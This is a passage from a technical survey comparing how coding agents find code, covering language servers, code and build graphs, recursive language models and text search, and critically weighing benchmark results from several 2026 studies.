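The warnings also worked on programs CGRizz had not used to create them. By the researchers' estimate, they covered 74 percent of the missed calls for WALA, 82 percent for Soot and 92 percent for OPAL, although the WALA figure varied widely between test groups. In a direct test on eight new programs, the modified tools flagged 75 to 83 percent of the causes. The study doesn't report how many warnings were needless, for the same reason that Islam and Guan couldn't count impossible links. That number matters because users would soon learn to ignore a tool that warned about every file.

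Small test programs were a poor guide to real software. Only 2.9 percent of the missed calls in real programs had a cause that also appeared in a suite of hand-written examples. The answer "No callers found, but one call in `admin.py` could not be resolved" is more useful to a coding agent than "no callers found", because the agent then knows which file to check before deleting the function.

### How coding agents get these tools in 2026

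Most products access program analysis through the Language Server Protocol, a standard format for queries between code editors and language servers. An agent that supports it can use the existing server for almost any common language. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a similar standard for connecting agents to tools of any kind. A server that follows it publishes a list of tools that any compatible agent can call. One project that Xu lists, mcp-language-server, wraps an ordinary language server so that agents can call it through this protocol.

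Other products connect to language servers without that extra layer. Docker's *LSP Tool* gives an agent up to 15 tools, including tools for definitions, references, call hierarchies and renaming, and hides those that the chosen server doesn't support. Its built-in instructions tell the model to look up references before it changes any symbol. Anthropic's *Rust Analyzer LSP* plugin connects Claude Code to the Rust language server. According to Kiro's *Code Intelligence*, Amazon's command-line agent has a built-in parser for 18 languages, and language servers are optional. *Faster C++ code intelligence for Copilot CLI with Whole Codebase Indexing* (Akinci, 2026) describes how GitHub's Copilot CLI can keep a persistent index of a whole C++ project, which several agents can share. That index needs a valid file describing how the project compiles.

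Tools also differ in how a model specifies a symbol. Docker's tools take a line and character position, so a model that miscounts may ask about the wrong symbol. OpenDev, the agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), takes a file path and a symbol name. Its rename tool changes references in code but not strings or comments. If an agent used it to rename the `total` in `billing.py`, the form that passes the text `total` to `run` would stop working, and only a text search would be likely to find that use beforehand.

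## Answering questions about codebases larger than the window

Django's 6.2 million tokens don't fit in a single prompt, so a model can answer a question about the whole project only if an external system stores the code and supplies parts of it on request. The simplest setup is a folder of files and a search command, and a more elaborate one adds a call graph.

### How a recursive language model reads its input

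Zhang and colleagues tested access to text with a method they call a recursive language model. The input stays in a Python session, and the model writes short programs that inspect it. These programs can also call a model on pieces of the input. A run goes as follows:

1. The application starts a Python session and stores the whole input in a variable called `context`. The session also contains a function, `llm_query`, which sends text to a language model and returns the reply.
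2. The application gives the main model the question, the length of the input and instructions for using the session. The input itself stays out of the model's context window.
3. The model writes some code, perhaps to print the beginning of the input or to list the files that contain a certain word.
4. The session runs the code and returns what it printed, cut to a limited length. The full results stay in the session's variables.
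5. The model reads the shortened output and writes more code, which may split the input and call `llm_query` on each piece.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model marks an answer as final, and the application returns it.

Suppose the input is the code of the imaginary shop, and the question is why customers still see yesterday's prices. The main model could write this:

```python
files = context.split("### FILE: ")
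likely = [f for f in files if "price" in f or "CACHE" in f]
notes = [llm_query("Could this delay price changes? Quote the line.\n" + f)
         for f in likely]
Final = llm_query("What causes the delay?\n" + "\n".join(notes))
```

The second statement keeps three of the shop's nine files: `billing.py`, `invoice.py` and `settings.py`. Each file gets its own call, with an otherwise empty context window. The call on `settings.py` should return the line that sets `CACHE_TTL`, and the last statement combines the replies into an answer. The main model never has any of the files in its window. The same program would work on a project with thousands of files, though it would make many more calls.

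An ordinary agent can also delegate work to other models, but it has to write out each request, so it can't easily make thousands. Its search results also pile up in its context. In a recursive language model, input length hardly affects how fast the main model's window fills. If the window holds K tokens and each turn adds at most c, the main model has about K/c turns. With GPT-5's 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens a turn, that is 136 turns, and each can start any number of calls.

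With the recursion depth set to 0, `llm_query` is unavailable and the main model can only run code. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model. At depth 2, the called model gets its own Python session and can make further calls.

### What the CodeQA scores measure

CodeQA is the code part of LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues' set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 percent on average. Zhang and colleagues used inputs of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. All the scores are multiples of two, as they would be with 50 questions.

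| Setup | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder-480B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the prompt | 24%* | 20%* |
| Agent that summarises its context whenever it fills | 58% | 50% |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in its prompt | 18%* | 12%* |
| OpenCode with the input in a file | 64% | 40% |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 58% | 66% |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62% | 56% |
| Recursive model, depth 2 | 66% | 54% |
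| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58% | 44% |

*Some runs exceeded the model's input limit.

GPT-5 probably scored higher than 24 percent on the CodeQA inputs that fit within its limit, so its overall score doesn't mean that it was guessing. Inputs that exceeded the limit apparently counted as wrong answers, since GPT-5 scored zero on another test whose inputs all had at least six million tokens.

The recursive versions scored far higher, but so did other methods that kept the input out of the prompt. When the researchers moved the input to a file, OpenCode rose from 18 to 64 percent, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1, rose from 12 to 62 percent. The recursive versions of GPT-5 scored between 58 and 66 percent. With only 50 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the differences are too small to rank these methods.

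Calling other models added little here, probably because a CodeQA question depends on a fixed number of files, so the work grows little with the size of the codebase. Qwen3-Coder did best with no such calls. Zhang and colleagues found that its code often contained syntax errors, and further levels of recursion gave it more chances to make them. Without an extra sentence in its prompt telling it not to call other models too often, it made thousands of calls for simple tasks.

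The calls matter more when the answer depends on nearly all of the input. On the quadratic test, where GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, the recursive version scored 43.9 at depth 0, 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3. OpenCode with the input in a file scored 4.8. Scores would probably differ in a similar way on a question such as "which pairs of functions in this project do the same job?", though the study didn't test questions of this kind.

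On CodeQA, the depth 1 version of GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its calls, cost 11 cents a question on average, compared with 13 cents for the single prompt and $1.31 for the summarising agent. On other tests, a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer cost much more than the rest.

The Python session held the code as a string, with no language server or call graph, so these results support giving a model access to text outside its window, but they are not evidence for giving it verified program facts.

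### Two ways to search for text

How an agent searches also affects its answers, even when it receives only text. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared two common designs on 720 open-ended questions about 15 Python projects, the largest with about 861,000 lines. In one design, the agent used an index to find passages similar in meaning to the question. In the other, a planning agent had a sub-agent search the files with grep and return only a summary, to keep raw search results out of the planner's context. Claude Code and similar command-line agents delegate searches this way.

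Across four models, the index agent answered 65.2 percent of the questions correctly and the delegating agent 46.2 percent. A correct answer cost 32 cents with the index and 74 cents with delegation. Much of the accuracy gap came from Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 89.3 percent with the index and 39.7 percent with delegation. For the other three models, the gap averaged about nine points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority of three software engineers on 84 percent of a sample of 800 answers.

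The delegating agent's largest problem was passing information between the planner and the sub-agent, which accounted for 414 of its 990 failures. In 91 percent of those cases it still returned a fluent answer. If all 414 runs had succeeded, it would have had 576 failures, fewer than the index agent's 631, but some of them would no doubt have failed for other reasons. The study didn't include a grep agent that worked without delegating, so it doesn't show that an index beats grep.

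The two agents failed in similar ways. Their most common fault was a confident answer about the wrong file or mechanism, usually a spurious substitution. This fault made up 48.2 percent of the index agent's failures and 42.3 percent of the delegating agent's. The index agent was also more likely to claim that the code in question did not exist (14.9 against 8.5 percent of failures). A tool that resolves names might have prevented some of these mistakes, but neither agent had one.

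### A parsed graph against file search

*Codebase-Memory* (Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues, 2026) compares a graph of the code directly with text search. The program builds the graph by parsing code in 66 languages and storing the functions, classes, imports and calls in a database. An agent queries the database through 14 tools, one of which follows chains of calls. Building the graph took about six seconds for Django and three minutes for the Linux kernel, which has 28 million lines.

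The links in this graph vary in reliability. To decide which function a call refers to, the program first checks the file's imports and then looks for a function of that name in the same module. If both fail, it tries, in order, a function whose name occurs only once in the project, the candidate in the nearest module, and the function with the most similar name. Vogel and colleagues estimate that the import and same-module checks settle about 80 percent of calls in well-structured projects. Each link gets a confidence score, from 0.95 for an exact import match to 0.30 for a similar name.

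The program also works out the types of variables for Go, C and C++, but not for Python. In the shop, `i.amount()` in `report.py` may run either of two methods, and the nearest-module rule would probably link it to only one. The program always builds the same graph from the same input, but some of the links are guesses made by fixed rules.

The comparison tested two agents, both running Claude Opus 4.6, on 12 kinds of question about one real project in each of 31 languages. The graph agent scored 0.83 for answer quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent that searched and read files scored 0.92. The graph agent used about 1,000 tokens and 2.3 tool calls per question, while the file-search agent used about 10,000 tokens and 4.8 calls.

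Answering from the graph took far fewer resources, but the answers were somewhat worse. On questions that follow links, such as which functions have the most callers, the graph matched or beat file search in 19 of the 31 languages. File search was better at questions that required the full source and, in 10 languages, at finding every call site. The widest gap was in a C project full of macros, which are short names that the compiler replaces with other code before it translates the program. The parser doesn't expand macros, and the graph agent scored 0.58 against 1.00 for file search.

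Vogel graded the answers, and a single project is a small sample of a language. Both problems would be more serious if the tool had done better. Vogel and colleagues suggest using the graph for questions about structure and file search for the rest, but they didn't test that combination.

### A map of how a project is built

A graph did improve accuracy in *Repository Intelligence Graph* (Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai, 2026). The graph records the programs and libraries that a project builds, the dependencies among them, what each test covers and which outside packages the project needs, but not functions or calls. For projects that use CMake, a common build system, an extractor reads this information from CMake's own output. Each entry points to the build file that supports it, and the extractor writes "unknown" where it can't determine something. The whole graph goes into the agent's context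 at the start. The largest took up about 15,000 tokens.

Claude Code, Cursor and Codex each answered 30 questions about eight projects, once with their usual tools and once with the graph as well. With the graph, average accuracy rose from 86.8 to 96.5 percent, an average relative gain of 12.2 percent per project, and the agents finished in about half the time. The simplest project, a single small program, had little room for improvement because accuracy was already 98.9 percent without the graph. Accuracy rose from 67.8 to 84.4 percent in a web application written in TypeScript, Rust, Go and Python, where an agent without the graph has to piece together several build systems.

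The test favoured the graph in several ways. Seven of the eight projects were synthetic, built by the researchers with an AI assistant. They made five of the eight graphs by hand because their extractor handles only CMake. They also wrote the questions, and defined medium-difficulty questions as those whose answers the graph contains directly. Accuracy rose by a relative 19.0 percent on these questions, compared with 3.7 percent on the easy ones. The result shows that agents use a correct description of a project when they have one, but not whether an ordinary written overview with the same information would have worked as well.

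In four cases, all involving Cursor, the agent answered correctly without the graph but wrongly with it. Each question was about everything that a failure would affect. Without the graph, Cursor usually searched the build files at length and found the full set. With it, Cursor read the direct dependents and stopped, although the graph also contained the indirect ones. When the researchers told it to follow every link, it gave the complete answer.

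### How much of the query the model writes

A program-analysis tool can return a correct result for a query that doesn't match the question. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, measured how often this happens with Joern, the analyser whose call graphs missed so many functions in asciinema. The test had 20 tasks on two Java projects, such as tracing how a user's input reaches a database call. The models turned each request into an analysis in one of three ways:

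- The model wrote a query in Joern's own language, which few programmers use and which is therefore probably rare in training data.
- The model filled in a form with fixed fields, and an ordinary program turned the form into a query.
- The model called analysis tools in a loop of up to ten steps and then wrote an answer.

For the database request, the model fills in a form with the query type, starting point and end point. It still has to infer that Java programs usually reach a database through a method called `execute`, but it doesn't have to write Joern syntax. The table shows how often each method produced the correct result.

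| Model | Writes the query | Fills in the form | Calls tools in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | excluded |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

When Qwen 2.5 72B wrote its own queries, 98.3 percent ran without an error, but only 43.3 percent returned the right result. In more than half of the runs, Joern ran the wrong query and returned a result with no sign of the error. The form helped the large models most. The small models often filled it in incorrectly, and between a third and a half of their attempts never reached Joern.

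The loop did worst even though it used about eight times as many tokens as the form. Qwen 2.5 72B solved 13 of the 20 tasks at least once with the form, but only six of those 13, and no others, with the loop. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a program compared the loop's written answer with Joern's raw output. A more lenient comparison raised the loop's score from 25.0 to 35.0 percent.

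The form also had an advantage because Narasimhan wrote it by hand to cover every task in the test. It can't express a question that its fields don't allow for. The models tested were small or older open models, and a strong 2026 model would probably write better queries and lose track of the task less often. No model in the study searched the Java files with grep, so the study compares ways of using an analyser but doesn't show whether one was needed.

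### Strong agents that already have grep

Facts from a graph may add little for strong agents, as srijan found in *Does graphify help coding agents on big codebases?* (2026). Graphify builds a graph of a project's calls and imports, and one user had reported that Claude Code gave similar answers with fewer tokens without it. To test this, srijan ran 360 trials in October 2026 on three large projects: Airflow in Python, VS Code in TypeScript and Spring in Java. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol each answered 12 questions three times in each of five setups.

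In one setup, agents had only their built-in search and file reading. Another added a note below each search result listing where the name was defined, what called it and what imported it. Agents could also get these facts through two graph tools. The notes and tools were prototypes for this test, without the instructions that normally come with graphify, so the results don't measure the released product.

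Claude Code's F1 rose from 0.961 with search alone to 0.982 with the notes, and Codex's rose from 0.995 to 0.997. The agents found the right files with grep in their first few calls and then read the files to check, and the notes replaced none of that reading. Claude Code's gain closed about half the gap to a perfect score, but with only 12 questions it could easily be chance. A later version of the notes cut token use by about 13 percent at similar accuracy, though in only 15 trials.

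The main test came after about 660 other trials, many of them on questions that were too easy. Search alone scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on one set of questions from 14 projects, and srijan stopped that run early because the run couldn't have shown a difference. On 12 bug reports, the notes didn't improve accuracy and added about 7 percent to the cost. Agents that could use the graph tools never called them in 60 trials.

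One early run did favour the graph. On questions about the callers of functions in graphify's own code, agents found 77% to 83% of the correct answer without the notes and all of it with them. The run covered only one small project, used questions written for the test, and had only 9 to 15 trials per setup.

A tool developer's own test, *Graph Token-Usage Benchmark*, similarly found that Codex made no graph calls in 30 runs where they were optional. When the graph was its only option, its success rate on two kinds of task rose from 80 to 100 percent, but it used 1.2 to 2.2 times as many tokens. Claude passed 119 of 120 runs across all the setups, so its results don't show whether the graph affects accuracy.

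In another round of the *Graph Token-Usage Benchmark*, Codex passed all 36 runs without the graph. With only the graph, it passed 30, then all 36 after the developer fixed a fault. The tests are small and the developer had an interest in the outcome, but the results do not show that the graph improved the pass rate.

### Which baseline each study used

The largest gain in these studies comes from the only comparison with raw prompting.

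| Study | What the baseline could use | Baseline score | Score with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 | one prompt, no tools | 24% | 58 to 66% (recursive model) |
| Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | grep through a sub-agent | 46.2% | 65.2% (index of text) |
| Vogel and colleagues | file search and reading | 0.92 | 0.83 (code graph) |
| Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai | three agents' usual tools | 86.8% | 96.5% (build graph) |
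| Narasimhan, Qwen 2.5 72B | queries the model writes for Joern | 43.3% | 58.3% (form) |
| srijan, two agents | built-in search and reading | F1 0.961 and 0.995 | F1 0.982 and 0.997 (notes from a graph) |

Only three of the rows compare a graph with text search, and their results range from a loss of nine points to a gain of almost ten. The kind of question probably explains much of that range. The build graph held the answers to questions that would otherwise have required reading several build systems. The code graph was tested on questions about source text that it doesn't store. The questions about Airflow, VS Code and Spring asked for lists of functions, files or call chains, and strong agents could already find almost all of these with grep.

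Even the code graph would probably have looked successful compared with raw prompting, because one of its test projects, Django, doesn't fit in a prompt.

Token savings also depend on how the agent uses the graph. Vogel and colleagues' agent used a tenth of the tokens because it answered largely from the graph and read little source code. The agents in srijan's test kept opening files to check the notes, so even the improved notes saved only about 13 percent. Skipping that check probably accounts for much of the saving in Vogel and colleagues' test, and it may also have contributed to the lower quality.

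## Finding every reference and changing each one

To change a function's arguments, a programmer has to find every place that calls the function and edit each one. A single missed call can break the program, whereas an answer to a general question about a codebase can leave something out and still be useful. Even if the chance of missing any one call is small, the chance of missing at least one grows quickly with the number of calls. Language servers look well suited to this work because they resolve names instead of matching text. Xu tested whether they make agents better at it.

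### What Xu compared

Xu gave an agent one of four sets of search tools. In every setup the agent could also open and edit files.

| Setup | Tools for finding code |
|---|---|
| Text search only | grep |
| Language server only | queries for definitions, references and the symbols in a file |
| Free choice | both |
| Server first | both, with an instruction to try the server first |

The models were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Most tasks came from the requests library and some from two TypeScript projects, remeda and hono. The samples were small, with six bug reports, five or six functions per repository for listing call sites, and six renames. Xu ran each task two or three times per setup. Xu also planned a setup with a ready-made summary of the repository instead of a live server, but did not run it.

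On the bug reports, where the agent only had to name the file to change, the extra token use with the server ranged from 6 percent for Opus to 118 percent for Sonnet. Only Haiku used fewer tokens with the server, about 26 percent fewer, because with grep it spent many rounds sorting through false matches. When Opus could use both tools, it made 50 grep calls and no server queries. When told to try the server first, it made four server queries and 51 grep calls, and its success rate fell from 100 to 89 percent.

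### Listing every call site

A language server should have its clearest advantage when the task is to list every call site of a function. Xu chose five functions in requests and scored each list against pyright's references. The results for Opus, with 15 runs per setup, were:

| Setup | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search only | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.706 | 1,136 |
| Language server only | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.778 | 1,347 |
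| Free choice | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.706 | 1,354 |
| Server first | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.710 | 1,499 |

With only the server, Opus listed no false call sites, which accounts for the whole gain in F1. Recall did not improve, and the agent used 19 percent more tokens. Sonnet's F1 rose by 0.083 with 12 percent more tokens, and Haiku's rose by 0.013 with 7 percent fewer.

In the free-choice setup, where Opus could use both the server and grep, it used the server about 45 percent of the time. Its scores matched those of grep alone, but the extra cost was the same as in the server-only setup. One possible reason for the scores, which Xu did not test, is that the agent merged the two sets of results and so brought grep's false matches back into its list.

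The recall figures are puzzling, because an agent that queries pyright and copies out the result should match a list that also comes from pyright. With grep alone, all three models had exactly the same F1, 0.706, although Haiku is much weaker than Opus. A lack of thoroughness would probably have varied between models, which casts doubt on Xu's conclusion that agents are not thorough enough and that no search tool can fix this.

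The scoring may be responsible. A language server's references normally include import lines, which an agent asked for call sites would leave out. In the imaginary shop, `checkout.py` contains two references to the `total` in `billing.py`, an import and a call. An agent that lists only the call is correct but gets a recall of 0.5 for that file. One of Xu's five functions had all its uses in a single file, where no import is needed, and both grep and the server scored a perfect F1 on it. The paper describes the answer key only as pyright's reference set, so this explanation is a guess, but someone could check it against the public raw results.

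A test on a larger project also suggests that agents can do better than two thirds. In *Why you should use Language Server Protocol (LSP) with Claude Code* (Winter, 2026), a post on software-testing company CircleCI's blog, Claude Code had to find every call site of the functions `trigger`, `track` and `effect` in Vue core, which has about 149,000 lines of TypeScript. These names also occur in many unrelated places. Opus 4.8 found all 11, 20 and 260 call sites, respectively, with either grep or a language server. Sonnet 4.6 found them all with the language server, but with grep it found 9 of the 11 calls to `trigger` and 249 of the 260 calls to `effect`.

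Finding 249 of 260 calls is a recall of about 96 percent, but changing `effect` based on that list would leave the other 11 broken. The six runs also cost slightly less with the server ($1.88) than with grep ($2.02). To get this saving, Winter had to tell Claude Code to prefer the server and trust its results instead of reopening each file. The post gives results for one run per combination of model, function and tool, so Sonnet's two incomplete lists may be partly due to chance.

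Agents miss far more when they have to search for a pattern rather than a name. *Generating Complex Code Analyzers from Natural Language Questions* (2026) asked 182 questions, such as where a program builds a web cookie from untrusted input, and compared the answers with those of existing analysers. Claude Code, using text tools, had an average recall of 0.50 per question. Its recall was only 0.21 when all the locations were pooled, which gives more weight to questions with long answers, so it must have missed most of the locations on the questions with the longest answers. Merlin, a system that writes an analyser for each question, had a recall of 0.62 per question and 0.64 pooled. The existing analysers can report false locations, so some of the misses may not be mistakes.

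### How much ambiguous names matter

In Xu's experiment, the server's benefit depended mainly on how often a function's name appears in the code with some other meaning. The gain was large in one TypeScript project and absent in the other:

| Repository | Language | Precision with grep | F1 with grep | F1 with the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remeda | TypeScript | 1.00 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| requests | Python | 0.76 | 0.706 | 0.778 |
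| hono | TypeScript | 0.51 | 0.451 | 0.697 |

The functions in remeda have distinctive names, so grep made no false matches and the server had nothing to correct. Xu chose functions in hono whose names collide with other text, and the server's F1 there was 0.245 higher, with 12 percent fewer tokens. The differences within hono were larger still:

| Function in hono | F1 gain from the server | Precision with grep |
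|---|---|---|
| `parseAccept` | +0.550 | 0.07 |
| `stream` | +0.428 | 0.25 |
| `html` | +0.265 | 0.18 |
| `getRuntimeKey` | +0.150 | 0.71 |
| `escapeToBuffer` | +0.080 | 0.84 |
| `decodeBase64` | none | 1.00 |

A precision of 0.07 means about 13 wrong places for every right one. Changing them all would damage a lot of unrelated code.

Much of the steady rise in the server's benefit follows from the definition of F1, so it is not a separate finding about agents. Suppose recall is 0.66 with either tool. If the server's precision is 1.00, its F1 is 2 × 1.00 × 0.66 / 1.66, or 0.80. If grep's precision is 0.25, its F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 0.66 / 0.91, or 0.36. The difference before rounding is 0.43, almost exactly what Xu measured for `stream`. The useful finding is that grep's precision can range from 0.07 to 1.00 within one repository, which makes the repository's language or size a poor guide to which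 tool to use.

The most extreme figure may be exaggerated. `parseAccept` is not an everyday word like `html` or `stream`, and Xu mentions tests among the sources of name collisions. If the answer key left out real calls in test files, finding them lowered grep's score.

### Renaming

To test whether agents could change references as well as list them, Xu had them rename six helper functions in the requests library, each used in two to six files. A rename passed if the library still loaded and no file contained the old name. Every server in this test was pyright with all source files already open. In one setup pyright returned only file names and line numbers, and in another it returned each reference with two lines of code on either side.

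| Setup | Renames that passed | Average share of files fully converted |
|---|---|---|
| Text search only | 100% | 100% |
| Server, locations only | 67% | 93.0% |
| Server, with source lines | 83% | 95.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, the locations-only server failed three quarters of the renames, but in the results it failed one third. With six functions, the difference between 83 and 100 percent is one function.

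#### An index that is not ready

Xu could not run this comparison at first because the servers returned incomplete results. An earlier server, python-lsp-server, found only 5 of 15 references to a helper called `to_native_string`, while pyright found 14. But pyright did not find all 14 until the files that use the function were open. When the agent asked for references straight away, pyright returned only the definition. Waiting 40 seconds did not help. Opening all 19 source files fixed the problem and took about 15 seconds per run.

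The TypeScript server had the same fault. A query about `purry`, a function used in 108 files of remeda, returned one result until the server finished indexing, about ten seconds later. An agent that queries too early gets a short, well-formed answer with no error and may conclude that nothing else uses the function. Serena, a widely used tool that gives agents access to language servers, can build the index beforehand and waits for the server before it returns references across files.

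#### Locations without code

A file name and line number don't show what the line contains, so the agent has to open the file before editing it. Agents given only locations averaged 15.2 file reads per run. When the results included the source lines, they averaged 3.2, compared with 4.3 with grep, which also prints each matching line. Adding the source lines also reduced token use by 19 percent, and one more rename in six passed. The missing source lines also explain most of the extra tokens in the call-site test, because each additional file read resends the whole conversation to the model.

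#### Names that are not references

Both server setups failed to rename `default_hooks` because they missed the same line, a comment that mentions the function's return type. Pyright correctly returned only the six real references. A comment can't stop a library from loading, so the rename must have failed the search for leftover names. That check is a text search, which gives grep an advantage in this test. Still, a comment that names a function that no longer exists misleads readers, and old names in strings can cause worse problems.

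Renaming the shop's `total` in `billing.py` to `order_total` shows why neither tool is enough:

| Where `total` appears | Text search finds it | Server lists it | The rename must change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| definition in `billing.py` | yes | yes | yes |
| import and call in `checkout.py` | yes | yes | yes |
| import in `refund.py` | yes | yes | yes |
| definition in `stats.py`, import and call in `dashboard.py` | yes | no | no |
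| comment in `checkout.py` about charging "the total" | yes | no | no |
| the text `total` that a form sends to `admin.py` | yes | no | yes |

The text search finds everything that has to change, but also four lines that must stay as they are. The server's list has no wrong entries but leaves out the form. Changing `dashboard.py` by mistake would probably cause an error as soon as the file loads, but if nobody updates the form, the program loads normally and fails only when an administrator uses the form.

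Xu's test was easier for grep than the shop would be, because the helpers the paper names, `to_native_string` and `default_hooks`, are unlikely to occur with any other meaning. Renaming hono's `html` would have better tested how often agents change the wrong lines. The agents also couldn't use the rename operation that most language servers have, which changes every code reference in one step. It would have avoided most of the editing, and a text search afterwards could have found the references in comments and strings. Xu's study didn't test this combination.

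Server queries didn't help with ordinary bug fixes either. On six real single-file fixes from the requests library, agents with grep alone passed the tests 83 percent of the time, agents with both tools 58 percent, and agents told to use the server first 75 percent. These fixes didn't require finding calls in other files, so the server was of little use.

### Files that share no words with the request

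In all of these tests the agent has a name to look up. Paipuru (2026), in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, studied requests that name one file but also require changes in others. The test used a small web application written in Python, with about 3,500 lines in 40 source files, and 30 tasks in three groups of ten:

- In keyword tasks, words in the request lead to every file needed. An example is changing the error message "incorrect email or password".
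- In import tasks, the other files are two to four import links away from the one that the request names. An example is moving a security class to a new file, which affects three more files.
- In hidden tasks, the other files share no words with the request, in Paipuru's classification. An example is adding a `logger` parameter to the class `BaseRepository`, which also requires a change in `database.py`, the file that creates the objects.

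Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 attempted each task about three times in each of three setups: alone, with a list of the ten files that best matched the request's keywords, and with CodeCompass, a tool that returns all files directly linked to a given file by imports, inheritance or object creation. A parser built the graph of these links from the code. In the CodeCompass setup, the agent was instructed to query the graph first and read every file it returned before editing.

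Of 270 planned trials, 258 finished. The measure was coverage, the share of the required files that the agent opened or edited.

| Task group | Claude Code alone | With keyword list | With CodeCompass | Trials that called CodeCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 90.0% | 100.0% | 88.9% | 6 of 27 |
| Import | 79.7% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Hidden | 76.2% | 78.2% | 99.4% | 31 of 31 |

The gain of 23 points on hidden tasks is large, and ten tasks contributed to it. But coverage counts a file as soon as the agent opens it. An agent that reads `database.py` and doesn't change it still scores 100 percent, and opening irrelevant files doesn't lower the score. Paipuru did not run any of the edited code. The CodeCompass instructions also told agents to read all the neighbouring files, which raises coverage almost by definition. The other two setups had no such instruction, so the result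 combines the effect of the graph with the effect of the instruction.

Text search could also have found the hidden files. The graph shows that `database.py` imports `base.py` and creates an object from its class, which is hard to do in Python without writing the name of the class or its file, so a search for `BaseRepository` would very likely have found `database.py`. The agents without the graph listed and read the files in the folder of repository classes, but `database.py` is in a different folder. The test therefore shows that these agents often didn't run the search they needed, and that a tool that returns a file's neighbours can make up for this.

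The application is also small enough that an agent could open every file instead of searching. At 10 to 20 tokens a line, its code comes to 35,000 to 70,000 tokens. Paipuru chose a small project so that trials would finish in reasonable time, but the results may not carry over to a project where one file has hundreds of neighbours and an agent can't read them all.

No agent called CodeCompass's graph on the import tasks, for which it seems best suited, so its effect there was not measured. The 3-point drop compared with Claude Code alone is small relative to the spread between trials, and Paipuru suggests that the longer instructions caused it.

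#### Why the unused tool makes comparisons difficult

In 51 of the 88 trials with CodeCompass (58 percent), the agent never called it, despite being told to. Coverage averaged 99.5 percent when the agent used the tool and 80.2 percent when it didn't. Paipuru takes this as evidence that the tool works and that the remaining problem is getting agents to use it.

This comparison can't show that, because the agents chose when to use the tool and Paipuru changed the instructions for only one group of tasks. Of the 37 trials that used the tool, 31 were on hidden tasks. The 51 that didn't were all on keyword or import tasks, so the two averages mostly cover different tasks.

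Only the keyword group includes both trials that used the tool and trials that didn't. By my calculation from the published averages, coverage was about 100 percent in the six trials that used it and about 86 percent in the 21 that didn't. Six trials are too few for a firm conclusion, and the agent may have queried the graph on the tasks where the graph's neighbours were most obviously relevant.

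In the first round of the hidden tasks, 30 of 35 trials called CodeCompass, and average coverage was 96.6 percent. Paipuru then moved the instruction to use the tool into a mandatory checklist at the end of the prompt, and every trial called it. Most of the gain in coverage came before this change, but the published figure of 99.4 percent was measured with a prompt that Paipuru had adjusted after seeing results on the same tasks.

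Other researchers have had the same trouble getting agents to use such tools. In a 20-task pilot for *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an agent with an optional call-graph tool mostly used grep instead. In CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), agents with both a search index and local files skipped the index whenever the issue named a file, until they were required to query it. A fair test of a tool should assign it at random and count every trial, including those in which the agent ignored it. By that standard, overall coverage in Paipuru's study was 88.3 percent with CodeCompass, 87.1 percent with the keyword list and 82.0 percent with neither.

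### Results from larger studies

Larger studies have tested similar tools on complete tasks, where finding the right code is only one step. CodeScaleBench, a benchmark by Jarmak, has 370 tasks in repositories of up to 35 million lines. Agents either searched local files or reached the same code through a search server from Sourcegraph, Jarmak's employer. The server raised the share of needed files among the first ten results from 0.120 to 0.272. The average task reward rose by only 0.035, with a 95 percent interval of 0.013 to 0.058. Jarmak notes that this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats tasks from the same repository as independent.

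Sourcegraph analyzed 288 of these tasks and found no real change in the completion rate. About 74 percent of the tasks were solvable with grep alone, and 38 percent of the prompts named a path, symbol or directory, so better search had little room to help. The server cut costs by 15 to 51 percent on tasks where the agent with local files had searched widely. Where that agent had found the code within seven searches, the server added an average of 15 cents. Sourcegraph sells the server, but the finding on completion does not favor its product.

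Codebase size seems to be a weak guide to whether extra tools help. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* reports that agents with only local tools begin to struggle above roughly 400,000 lines, and that below that size, extra tools lowered the average reward by 0.08. The analysis of the 288 tasks puts more weight on how widely the relevant code is scattered, since a very large repository is easy to search if everything needed is in one folder. Scatter fits Xu's results better than size does, because the repositories were all small and the server's benefit still ranged from nothing to +0.55.

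Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, tested a graph of code and its dependencies on 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and 87 tasks from the harder SWE-Bench Pro. They used four configurations of two agents and several models, for a total of eight comparisons. The pass rate changed clearly in one comparison, by 5.3 points. Costs rose clearly in four, by 8 to 28 percent, and fell clearly in none.

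These agents, unlike Paipuru's, used the graph between two and eight times per task on average, so failure to use it can't explain the result. Claude Code re-read previously retrieved code at least 75 percent less often, but each graph query returned 8 to 17 times as many tokens as an ordinary search. It also stopped handing exploration to a cheaper model, so the main model did that work at three times the price per token. In three other comparisons, the agents ran graph queries in addition to their usual searches, not in place of them.

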